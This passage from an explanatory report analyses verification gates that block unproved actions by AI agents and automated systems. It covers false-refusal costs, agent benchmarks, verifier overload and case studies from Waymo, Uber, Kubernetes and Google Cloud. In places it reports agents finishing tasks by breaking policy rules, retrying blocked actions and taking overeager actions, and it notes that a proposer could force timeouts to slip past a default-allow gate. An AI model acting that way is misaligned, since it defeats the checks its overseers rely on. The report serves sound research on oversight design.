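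| False-refusal rate | Refused safe actions, divided by all proposed safe actions |
| Task completion | Finished tasks, divided by attempted tasks |
| Time in fallback | Time under the fallback's control, divided by total running time |

Time in fallback depends on both the timeout rate and how long each fallback lasts. On the grid, a 2 percent timeout rate means about six fallbacks a day. If each lasts for one five-minute interval, the grid spends 2 percent of its time in fallback. If the local power stations have to run for an hour once they start, it spends up to 24 percent of its time there.

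The gate's effect on task completion depends on whether the operator counts tasks that the system finished by breaking a rule. *Soteria* tested agents on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long, multi-step tasks. Without a gate, Claude Opus 4.6 finished 30.2 percent of the tasks, but only 11.6 percent without breaking a rule. With the gate and a verified plan, it finished 18.6 percent and broke no rules. The gate cut raw completion by more than a third and raised compliant completion by more than half.

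### Why the timeout rate isn't the false-refusal rate

Some actions that time out are unsafe, so refusing them loses no useful work. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to judge agents' work. On one software task, a program written by the model Kimi K3 timed out on six of 15 test cases, and five of those six contained incorrect work. A default-deny gate using this verifier would have timed out on 40 percent of the cases but wrongly refused only one.

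A gate can also refuse safe actions without timing out. The checks in *NOMOS* take microseconds, but during development one rule refused 95.9 percent of the calls it checked in runs where the agent had completed its task. The designers found the fault by replaying the gate over transcripts of an agent that had worked without one. This is an easy way to look for false refusals, but someone still has to inspect the refused calls, because an agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule.

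An operator can run the timed-out searches for longer offline to estimate how many safe actions the gate refused. Suppose 100 actions time out, and the longer searches prove 70 safe and 10 unsafe. The other 20 could be either, so the gate refused between 70 and 90 safe actions.

A better search method can reveal even more false refusals than a longer search. In *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026), Z3 solved 141 problems with a limit of 20 minutes each. With a language model guiding it, Z3 solved 701 under the same limit. So at least 560 of the problems Z3 failed to solve alone could be solved within that limit.

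### How refusals compound

Suppose the gate refuses each action with probability r, independently of the others. The share of n-action tasks that meet no refusal is then

(1 − r)^n.

| Refusal rate per action | 10 actions | 50 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 0.4% | 96% | 82% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A 2 percent refusal rate sounds low, but nearly two-thirds of 50-action tasks would meet at least one refusal.

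The middle row is close to a real system. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Claude Code sends each tool call through a classifier that looks for harmful actions. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter, reports that Anthropic measured a false-refusal rate of 0.4 percent on real traffic. But the classifier missed 17 percent of overeager actions. A gate that needs a proof for every action can't keep its refusal rate low by letting such actions through.

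A refusal doesn't have to end the task. If the proposer finds an acceptable alternative after a share g of refusals, the share of tasks that survive is

[1 − r(1 − g)]^n.

If the verifier refuses 2 percent of actions (r) and the proposer recovers from 80 percent of refusals (g), 82 percent of 50-action tasks finish. The same share would finish if r were 0.4 percent and every refusal ended the task. Helping the proposer recover can therefore raise task completion as much as cutting the verifier's refusal rate to a fifth.

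#### When refusals aren't independent

Hard cases tend to cluster in the same tasks. If the gate refuses half the actions in 4 percent of tasks and none in the rest, the average refusal rate is still 2 percent, but 96 percent of tasks have no refusals, instead of 36 percent. The other 4 percent probably can't be completed, since a 50-action task would have about 25 refusals.

*MASTA* (2026) gives some evidence that timeouts cluster in certain tasks. In this system, AI agents write models of security protocols and check them with a prover called Tamarin. Of 1,567 prover calls, 29 (1.85 percent) timed out. These timeouts occurred in 14 of the 149 tasks, compared with about 26 if they had fallen at random across tasks. Some of the difference may arise because some tasks made more calls than others, but an operator should still record how many tasks have an action refused, as well as the percentage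 of actions refused.

Agents also retry blocked actions. When Sankar and colleagues' gate gave no reason for a denial, one small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, or about 1.9 attempts each. Counting every attempt makes the gate look stricter than it is, so the operator should count distinct actions too.

Repeating a search unchanged often fails. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) reran a model checker on 41 designs that had timed out, giving each a fresh ten minutes, and all 41 timed out again. Restarts with new random choices can do better, as described earlier, but a proposer that resubmits the same action may only add work.

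### How much do gated agents get done?

The best evidence on language-model agents comes from simulated customer service, where an agent uses tools to change bookings or orders and a benchmark checks the final database. Winston and colleagues put a Z3 check before the tool calls on 50 airline tasks and ran each task four times. About half of the calls that changed records were invalid without the check, compared with 29 percent with it. The agent also made slightly fewer correct calls with the check, so it removed some useful work.

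Overall success was only slightly higher with the check, but the agent was more consistent. As the number of trials rose from one to four, the share of tasks that succeeded in every trial fell by 40 percent without the check and by 26 percent with it. However, this check was the consistency gate described earlier, which doesn't block a call just because a fact is missing. A gate that required proof would probably have refused more correct calls.

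#### Generating another action

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that replaces a blocked call instead of just refusing it. Agent-C translates the policy and the agent's history into a formula and uses Z3 to check whether the proposed call fits. If it doesn't, Agent-C discards the call and has the language model generate another. For example, an agent that tries to open a customer's order too early may next generate a call to verify the customer's identity.

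Every agent with Agent-C followed the policy in every test, including tests with malicious users. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed without breaking the policy:

| Model | Retail, no gate | Retail, Agent-C | Airline, no gate | Airline, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

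The gains for Qwen3-32B, a much weaker model, are large partly because a task counts only if the model followed the policy. Without a gate, it did so in only 38 percent of the retail tasks, so its score there couldn't have been higher than that.

Agent-C's main drawback was that it slowed tasks down. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a gate, an increase of 44 percent. Agent-C releases a call only if Z3 confirms that it fits the policy, so it discards the call if a check times out after two minutes. The results don't separate these timeouts from calls that broke the policy.

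#### Less encouraging results

Sankar and colleagues tested five models on 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks. The agents succeeded on 72.7 percent of tasks without a gate, 68.9 percent with a gate that gave no reasons for its denials, and 70.9 percent with a gate that explained them. The difference between 72.7 and 70.9 percent is small enough that it may be due to chance. Success fell most on the retail tasks, from 73.9 to 66.0 percent even with explanations.

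In the same team's second experiment, a strict policy let agents read data but not change anything, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. Agents completed 1,918 tasks only without the gate. In 103 of these (5 percent), the first problem was a check that the gate couldn't evaluate. Most of the others needed a change that the policy didn't allow, such as making a booking or registering a patient, so a more permissive rule for undecided actions would have recovered few of these tasks.

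*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. It tested two small language models, each acting as its own verifier. After a blocked action, the agents completed at most 21 percent of tasks, and almost none in the harder retail settings. They also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that nobody has independently replicated the finding. The experiment also isn't a clean test of default-deny, because the system let the last proposal through after three rejections in a turn.

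The agents in *Soteria* recovered better, probably because they had a plan to return to. The system verifies a plan before the first tool call and shows the agent the remaining steps when it blocks a call. With this system, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.4 percent of retail tasks without violations, compared with 46.5 percent for the best alternative tested. The extra planning raised the cost per task from $0.37 without a gate to $0.64.

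Refusals can also waste time long after they happen. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on computers with restricted network access, files and privileges. Under the strictest settings, every agent completed fewer tasks, with losses of 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16 to 167 percent. Some of this was unavoidable, since seven of the 89 tasks could not be solved within the restrictions. But the agents saw each restriction only as an ordinary software error. They seldom gave up early, and most of the extra failures were wrong solutions or runs that timed out.

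#### How much of this comes from timeouts?

Default-deny probably blocks very little useful work when a proof search runs out of time, because policy checks on tool calls are usually easy. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) reports an average of 0.44 milliseconds for a check that uses Z3. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) reports that 99 percent of checks on a customer-service benchmark took less than 1.4 milliseconds, even with 43 rules to evaluate. The agent experiments therefore mostly measure how much useful work is lost by refusing actions that break a rule or lack permission.

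Studies that count timeouts separately mostly concern offline proofs, and their timeout rates vary widely. In *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), which translates logic puzzles into solver code, at most two of 4,600 Z3 runs per model exceeded 30 seconds. The rate in *MASTA* was nearly 2 percent. Z3 failed to solve most of the array problems mentioned above within 20 minutes. An operator whose gate checks storms or moving vehicles can't infer the gate's timeout rate from an airline chatbot's.

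### Overload

A gate can also time out because its verifier is busy with other actions. Suppose a verifier handles ten checks a second on average, and each action has a one-second deadline. In the standard queueing model, with requests arriving at random and most checks short but a few long, the average time to an answer when λ requests arrive each second is

1/(10 − λ) seconds,

and the share of answers that miss the deadline is e^−(10 − λ).

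| Requests per second | Average time to an answer | Late answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 s | 0.7% |
| 8 | 0.5 s | 14% |
| 9 | 1 s | 37% |
| 9.5 | 2 s | 61% |

On an idle verifier, only about one check in 22,000 would take more than a second. Almost all the timeouts in the table therefore come from waiting, and a better proof method for hard actions would barely reduce them.

Retries make this worse. Suppose the proposer resubmits every action that times out, and the verifier still finishes searches that have missed their deadlines. With six new actions a second, retries raise the total to only about 6.1, which the verifier can handle. But it can give at most about 6.9 answers a second on time. At seven new actions a second, the verifier seems to have 30 percent of its capacity to spare, but timeouts create retries faster than it can clear them. The queue then grows without limit, and the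 verifier stops doing useful work.

Slow verifiers need far more capacity. The language-model judge that *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* used for comparison averaged 15.3 seconds per check, and some checks took nearly three minutes. A team of agents that proposed one action a second would occupy more than 15 such judges at once, not counting retries.

#### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis ran into this kind of overload in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, although the scarce resource was human attention and no proof search was involved. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some of the taxis stopped with their hazard lights blinking and didn't cross, while others stopped in the middle of intersections and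 human drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's cars handled a power cut. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for a confirmation check before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed the responses. The waiting cars added to the congestion.

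Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. They were manageable as long as few cars needed one at the same time, but a city-wide power cut led a large part of the fleet to request them at once. The fallback of waiting at a junction had a similar weakness, because dozens of waiting cars can block the streets, whereas one is only a nuisance.

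As the power cut continued, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards, it began updating the whole fleet with information about regional power cuts, so the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures, coordinate with the city and update its training for first responders.

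Giving the cars better information could reduce requests for confirmation without lowering the standard of evidence, because a report of a power cut helps explain why a signal is dark. But the company hasn't published the number of requests, the waiting times or the test a car must pass before it crosses without confirmation. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better evidence and how much from requesting confirmation less often.

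### Reducing the cost without admitting unproved actions

Longer budgets and proposer-supplied certificates can reduce false refusals, as described earlier. Operators also have ways to use the verifier's time better.

#### Limit what enters the queue

If 12 actions a second arrive at the verifier in the example and the gate queues them all, the queue grows until nearly every answer is late. If the gate instead accepts 7.8 a second and immediately refuses the rest, it gets about 6.9 answers a second on time, and the refused proposers can start their fallbacks without waiting for the deadline.

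The gate should also drop searches that can no longer finish in time, unless late proofs are still useful. It should make proposers wait longer before each successive retry. A limit for each proposer keeps one faulty agent from using all the capacity. If the fallback also needs verification, the operator should reserve some capacity for it, because the system is most likely to need the fallback during an overload.

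#### Reuse proofs

Many systems face the same decisions repeatedly. A grid that returns to nearly the same state every weekday morning could reuse an earlier proof if its assumptions still hold. If stored proofs settled 60 percent of the eight requests a second in the table, the verifier would receive 3.2 requests a second, and late answers would fall from 14 percent to about 0.1 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because the new cases are likely to be harder than the repeated ones.

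Failed searches are worth storing too. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a training system that stores the verifier's results, so a model that resubmits an unchanged program uses up a turn but no verifier time. A gate could likewise store its undecided results and retry the search for a repeated action only when it has a new method, a new random seed or more time.

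#### Propose smaller actions

Smaller proofs are often easier. The planner in *Soteria* can build a plan from sub-plans that the verifier has already checked, such as the procedure for cancelling a booking. With these sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

Splitting an action into pieces can make a refusal more likely, because any one of the pieces can time out. Suppose a large action times out 10 percent of the time, and the proposer splits it into five. The chance of at least one timeout falls to 5 percent if each piece times out 1 percent of the time, but rises to 14 percent if each times out 3 percent of the time. A refusal partway through may also leave the work half done, as in the database migration described earlier. Checking the whole plan before the first step, as *Soteria* does, avoids much of this risk.

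#### Help the proposer revise

When Sankar and colleagues had each denial tell the agent which rule it had broken and give a hint, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 5.5 to 9.1 percent. That share is still small, though many of the other denied actions should never have gone ahead.

A gate can also suggest a correction. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the gate could suggest spending 40 instead, if the task allows a smaller amount. Sankar and colleagues built a search for such corrections and ran it on 252 past denials caused by the details of a call. It found a provably acceptable change for 88 of them, usually within a few milliseconds. The agents never received these suggestions, so their effect on task completion is unknown.

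Revising only the faulty part of an action also saves work. When Kamath and colleagues let a small model go back to the start of a faulty tool call instead of answering the whole prompt again, its success rate on retail tasks rose from 36.5 to 42.1 percent, and it discarded about 18 tokens each time instead of 257.

A timeout is harder to explain because there may be no broken rule. The gate can still report that it ran out of time, name the part of the specification it hadn't proved, and suggest a simpler action or a narrower range of conditions. If it reports only "denied", the proposer may abandon a good action. The agents in *MASTA* receive timeouts as a separate result, and can revise their model and check it again. All 14 tasks that hit a timeout still finished within their one-hour limit, but a grid with a five-minute deadline has much less time for a second attempt.

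## Why do gates get loosened, and what keeps them strict?

People complain about a gate's false refusals, but the accidents it prevents leave hardly any trace. Its operators therefore hear many reasons to loosen it and few to keep it strict, even when strictness is better.

The grid gate makes 105,120 decisions a year. Suppose, as before, that 2 percent of them time out, 2 percent of the timed-out settings are unsafe, and each false refusal costs £2,000. Suppose also that one unsafe setting in 100 causes a blackout, which costs £50 million. In an average year:

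- Default-deny costs about £4.1 million in false refusals.
- Default-allow lets through about 42 unsafe settings, which cause 0.42 blackouts at an expected cost of £21 million.

Default-deny is clearly cheaper by the expected-loss rule. But an operator who switched to default-allow would have about a two-thirds chance of avoiding a blackout in the first year, and a 28 percent chance of avoiding one for three years. Until the first blackout, the accounts would show a saving of £4.1 million a year and the safety record would look as good as before.

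### Browsers and revoked certificates

When a browser connects to a secure website, the site sends a certificate, a signed statement of the site's identity. If somebody steals the site's private key, the authority that issued the certificate can revoke it. The Chrome engineer Adam Langley explained on his blog, ImperialViolet (2011), that browsers were supposed to check whether a certificate had been revoked before accepting it. One way was to query the authority through a protocol called OCSP.

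These queries often failed for reasons other than an attack. For example, a hotel's Wi-Fi login page may need a secure connection while the network blocks all other traffic, including OCSP. If browsers had rejected every certificate they couldn't check, guests couldn't have logged in, and an outage at one certificate authority could have cut off large parts of the web. Browsers therefore accepted the certificate when the query failed, a form of default-allow that engineers call soft-fail.

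In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". An attacker has to intercept the victim's connection to the site to exploit a stolen key, and can usually block the OCSP query too. The checks were also slow, taking a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second, and they revealed to the certificate authority which sites people visited.

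Chrome stopped making these queries by default in most cases, and Google instead sent out a list of important revocations through Chrome's automatic updates. An attacker has to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation to defeat the list, but only has to block an OCSP query during the attack. Langley conceded in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) that the list was incomplete and couldn't handle large numbers of revocations.

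I think dropping the queries was reasonable, because they gave little protection against the attackers they were meant to stop. Most failed queries were harmless, so the average risk after a failure was tiny. During an attack, however, the attacker caused the failure, and harm was almost certain. A default-allow gate has the same weakness if its proposer can make the verifier time out.

Soft-fail works better when the attacker can't easily block the check. Langley's example is signed software. Someone who can email a victim a malicious program usually can't also intercept the victim's internet traffic.

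He also suggested two stricter designs. In one, certificates would expire after a few days. In the other, websites would have to attach a recent OCSP response to their certificates. With either design, the browser could refuse any certificate without fresh evidence, and hotel Wi-Fi would not cause false refusals. In the second design, the website gets the evidence in advance and has days to retry if a query fails. Similarly, a proposer that supplies its own proof does the searching before it reaches the gate.

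### Uber's one-second pause

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how Uber had limited the car's emergency braking.

The car was a Volvo with automatic emergency braking, which Uber had disabled while its own software was driving. Uber's software could also brake, but the company worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, so it added a rule called action suppression. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. The software did not alert the operator when this delay began.

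| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | About 44 mph | The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier movements at each switch |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | The software predicted a collision and began the one-second pause |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | The pause ended, and the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually |
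| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | The operator took the steering wheel |

The car slowed only gradually because, under a second rule, Uber's software braked hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. When the pause began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact, and it needed at least 27 m to stop at the software's braking limit of 7 m/s². So even without the pause, the software wouldn't have braked hard, though it would have sounded its alert a second earlier.

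Removing both rules would have helped more. Assuming the brakes responded at once, a rough calculation from the logged speeds gives an impact speed of about 30 mph. Uber later let its software increase the braking force four times as quickly, which would have cut that to just over 20 mph.

Uber relied on the human operator as the fallback, but had reason to doubt that this would work. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its rules on phone use. In autumn 2017 it reduced the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more test cars. The operator in Tempe was looking at her phone for much of the trip. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

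Uber was right to worry about false alarms, because needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. But it had weakened the automatic braking without making sure that the operator could brake in its place. After the crash, Uber shortened the pause in stages while watching for false alarms, then removed it, and reported no increase. By then the cars were limited to 25 mph, so this result may not hold at 45 mph. Uber also improved how its software tracks people. In its own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

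### Kubernetes admission webhooks

Kubernetes runs programs on a cluster of computers. Before carrying out a request to change the cluster, it can send the request to an admission webhook, a separate program that approves, rejects or modifies it. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, administrators can give the webhook 1 to 30 seconds to answer and choose what happens if it returns an error or doesn't answer in time. "Fail" rejects the request and "Ignore" lets it continue.

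Kubernetes made its default stricter by changing it from Ignore to Fail in the stable version of the webhook interface, according to its *Deprecated API Migration Guide*. The default time limit also fell from 30 seconds to 10, according to Google Cloud's *Kubernetes 1.22 deprecated APIs*.

Under "Fail", the cluster rejects every request that needs the webhook's approval whenever the webhook is down. Downtime of 0.1 percent is about 43 minutes a month. *Failing Closed*, from the documentation for the policy webhook Gatekeeper (not the Michigan control method of the same name), describes a worse problem. If an administrator deletes every machine in a cluster, the webhook stops too, because it runs on those machines. Adding a machine then requires approval from the webhook, which can't restart until there is a machine to run it.

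Webhooks have contributed to outages. In Jetstack's *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage*, a request that needed a policy webhook's approval timed out during an upgrade. The cluster's machines were then deleted and replaced in an endless loop, and every team using the cluster lost service. During an upgrade at Britain's Ministry of Justice (2020), new control machines started without networking and other essential components, which left the cluster running on a single control machine. The fix involved a label that exempts core system components from the policy webhook.

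Gatekeeper's default is Ignore, although Kubernetes has a stricter default. When its webhook is down, Gatekeeper relies on a later audit to find requests that broke the rules. That is reasonable for a rule about how teams label their programs, because somebody can correct a missing label the next day. A later audit is much less suitable for a rule against programs that could take over a machine, since it may come after the damage. Kubernetes (2022) suggests that critical controls could fail closed and less critical ones fail open.

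Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends letting webhooks that modify requests fail open, then validating the final version of each request. If the final check fails closed, the guarantee still holds when the first webhook is down. The cluster refuses only the requests that needed a modification and didn't get it.

### Google Cloud's quota check

A system called Service Control checks that each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota, or usage limit. In May 2025, Google added a new quota check without proper error handling. On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields reached every region within seconds. The new check crashed when it read the blank fields, and the rest of Service Control crashed too. This account comes from Google's incident report, which a customer reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

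Requests failed because the component that approved them had stopped working. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. But one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover because the restarting programs overloaded a database. According to Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), the outage affected dozens of products, including Gmail and Google Meet, but not rented infrastructure that was already running.

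Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts and make it fail open, so that it can still serve requests when a check fails. This is sensible for quotas, because a customer who exceeds a limit for an hour uses some extra computing capacity, whereas refusing requests disrupted businesses around the world. But failing open on authorisation could expose customers' private data, and Google's report doesn't specify whether the promise covers authorisation.

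Isolation would have helped even without failing open, because a crash in the quota check would have left the authorisation check running. Google also promised to send out policy data gradually, leaving time to detect errors. Both changes make outages rarer or smaller without letting unchecked requests through.

### Which ways of loosening keep the guarantee?

An operator under pressure to reduce refusals has several options besides switching to default-allow, and they have very different effects on the claim that every applied action is proved safe.

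| Change | Example on the grid | What happens to the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Default-allow | Apply a setting when its search times out | It is lost |
| Higher risk threshold | Accept a 2 percent chance of an overload instead of 1 percent | A weaker one holds |
| Weaker specification | Let lines run 10 percent over their rating for 15 minutes | It holds for the new specification only |
| Exemptions | Let one power station change its output without a check | It covers only the actions that are still checked |
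| Unsound faster verifier | Test a sample of wind speeds and report the setting as proved | It is lost, though the log still shows proofs |
| Larger budget or better sound method | Give the solver twice as long | It stands in full |

Raising the threshold is at least honest if the operator announces the change, but it may save little work. In the earlier interval-iteration example, the verifier needed 24 steps to show that a setting's risk was at most 1 percent. With a 2 percent threshold it would need 19, so doubling the threshold saves about a fifth of the steps.

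A weaker specification can be an improvement if the old one was too strict. Engineers may have evidence that a line can safely carry an extra 10 percent for 15 minutes, which would mean the old rule caused refusals for no benefit. They should base that argument on measurements of the line, because the number of refusals isn't evidence that the line is stronger.

Exemptions can also cause harm beyond the exempt actions. An overload from the unchecked power station can leave the gate with no setting it can prove safe, as any other unproved action can.

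Switching to an unsound verifier is probably the most dangerous change because it is the hardest to notice. If the gate allows unproved actions by default (default-allow), the log can still list which actions had no proof. An unsound verifier labels them "proved safe", so both the refusal rate and the apparent proof rate improve. Requiring the verifier to produce a certificate that a small trusted program can check prevents this.

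The higher cap for Linux's eBPF verifier belongs in the last row of the table. Waymo hasn't published enough to show where its revised confirmations at dark junctions belong.

### What keeps a gate strict?

#### Avoiding nuisance activations

The system that rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016 is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). When it predicts a crash, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't, it climbs at 5 g, as it did in 2016, and then returns control. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command lists three requirements for it in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions.

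Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system, ranks preventing collisions last among its priorities. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that kept pulling them away from the ground would disrupt their missions and lose their trust. Auto GCAS therefore takes over only in a narrow set of circumstances. The Air Force Research Laboratory credited it with saving ten aircraft and 11 pilots in the years after its introduction on F-16s in 2014.

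Those rescues are strong evidence that a system can save lives while rarely interfering. They don't show how many aircraft a stricter version would have saved, or whether pilots would have rejected it. Auto GCAS is also a default-allow system. The pilot's commands take effect unless the system predicts a crash, so it doesn't guarantee that every command is safe.

Uber also delayed intervention to avoid false alarms, but its delay began only once the car needed hard braking. At 43 mph, the car travelled about 19 m during that delay. Auto GCAS can wait as long as its climb would still clear the ground. Before adding a delay, a designer should calculate the last moment at which the fallback still works and make sure the delay ends before then.

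#### Exemptions that expire

Some exemptions are necessary. Kubernetes doesn't run webhooks on changes to their own configuration, so an administrator can always remove a faulty webhook. Its documentation also shows how to let users with a "breakglass" permission skip a webhook.

Exemptions are hard to get right. Gatekeeper's documentation warns that a ConfigMap, an ordinary-looking configuration object, can be essential to a cluster because some components use one to select which of them is in charge. The request that timed out in Jetstack's outage was an update to a ConfigMap. An administrator who has been through such an outage may exempt far more than necessary.

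A few rules can keep exemptions under control:

- Each exemption names the exact actions it covers, the reason for it and the person who approved it.
- It expires automatically, and the gate then checks those actions again.
- The gate logs every action that uses it.
- The proposer can't create, extend or approve one.

If a team adds two permanent exemptions a month, it will have 48 after two years. If each exemption instead expires after 30 days, the team will have about two at any time, plus any that were renewed. The case for expiry rests more on this kind of arithmetic than on measured results. Expiry can cause an outage if everyone has forgotten what an exemption was for, so the system should warn the exemption's owner beforehand and end it while engineers are at work.

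#### Separate control of the threshold

At the time of the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also did that job, and so was responsible both for keeping the test programme running and for judging whether it was safe.

The person who sets a gate's threshold shouldn't depend on the number of completed tasks for a bonus or promotion, even though one crash can't prove that a separate safety manager would have prevented it. Someone who is blamed only for accidents has an incentive to make the gate refuse too much, so their reviews should also cover false refusals. Technical permissions should match this division of responsibility. Kubernetes recommends limiting who can edit a webhook's configuration, since anyone who can change its failure policy from Fail to Ignore can loosen the gate without touching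 its rules.

#### Publishing refusals and near misses

Kubernetes counts webhook rejections by cause, so an administrator can see whether a webhook rejected a request because it broke a rule or because the webhook failed to answer. The sample output in its documentation shows 13 rejections for broken rules and two caused by errors. If errors cause many of the rejections, the administrator should repair the webhook or add capacity, and has no reason to change the rules.

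That counter covers only rejections. If an administrator sets a webhook to Ignore and the webhook breaks, requests go through unchecked and the counter doesn't rise. A default-allow gate therefore needs a separate count of the actions it let through without a completed check.

The operator can also finish timed-out searches offline to show what harm the gate prevented. On the grid, this could reveal up to 42 unsafe settings a year that default-deny had stopped. Managers who see these settings listed beside the £4.1 million cost of false refusals can make a much fairer decision than if they see only the cost. If the operator publishes its refusal rate, regulators and customers can notice when it falls suddenly and ask whether the verifier improved or somebody loosened the gate.

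### Can a strict gate compete?

A system with a well-run gate can still lose to a competitor without one. In the first version of ARIA's thesis, Dalrymple argues that safety doesn't matter unless the safe system is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". The programme therefore aimed to show that a verified controller could outperform unverified ones, and that a real organisation would adopt one.

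The thesis also applies this argument to international agreements, using a simple game-theoretic model. Each player decides whether to commit to using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the most dangerous period is over. The outcome depends on how many years the research takes and how much of unconstrained AI's profit the safe systems can earn in the meantime:

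- If the research takes too long and the safe systems earn too little, the players don't want an agreement.
- In a middle range, they would all benefit from an agreement, but each would do better by breaking it. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If the research is quick enough and the profits are high enough, each player's best choice is to cooperate as long as the others do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

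Dalrymple hoped to reach the third case in less than 15 years of research, with safe systems that delivered more than 5 percent of unconstrained AI's potential value. That low threshold applies to players who expect an agreement to protect them from catastrophe. A company choosing a grid controller would be unlikely to accept one that delivered only 5 percent of the value of a competing controller.

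False refusals put operators that use a gate at a competitive disadvantage. In the grid example, an operator without a gate saves about £4.1 million a year and will probably get through the first year without a blackout. A rule requiring every operator to use a gate would remove that advantage. So would insurance premiums that reflected the real risk of a blackout, if insurers could estimate it.

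In the May 2026 version of the thesis, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. AI had also progressed faster than expected, so ARIA redirected £18 million budgeted for fine-tuning AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and verification.

Without such a consensus, individual companies and national regulators will make more of the decisions about gates. Better verification tools could make it easier for them to keep gates strict by speeding up proofs and reducing false refusals.
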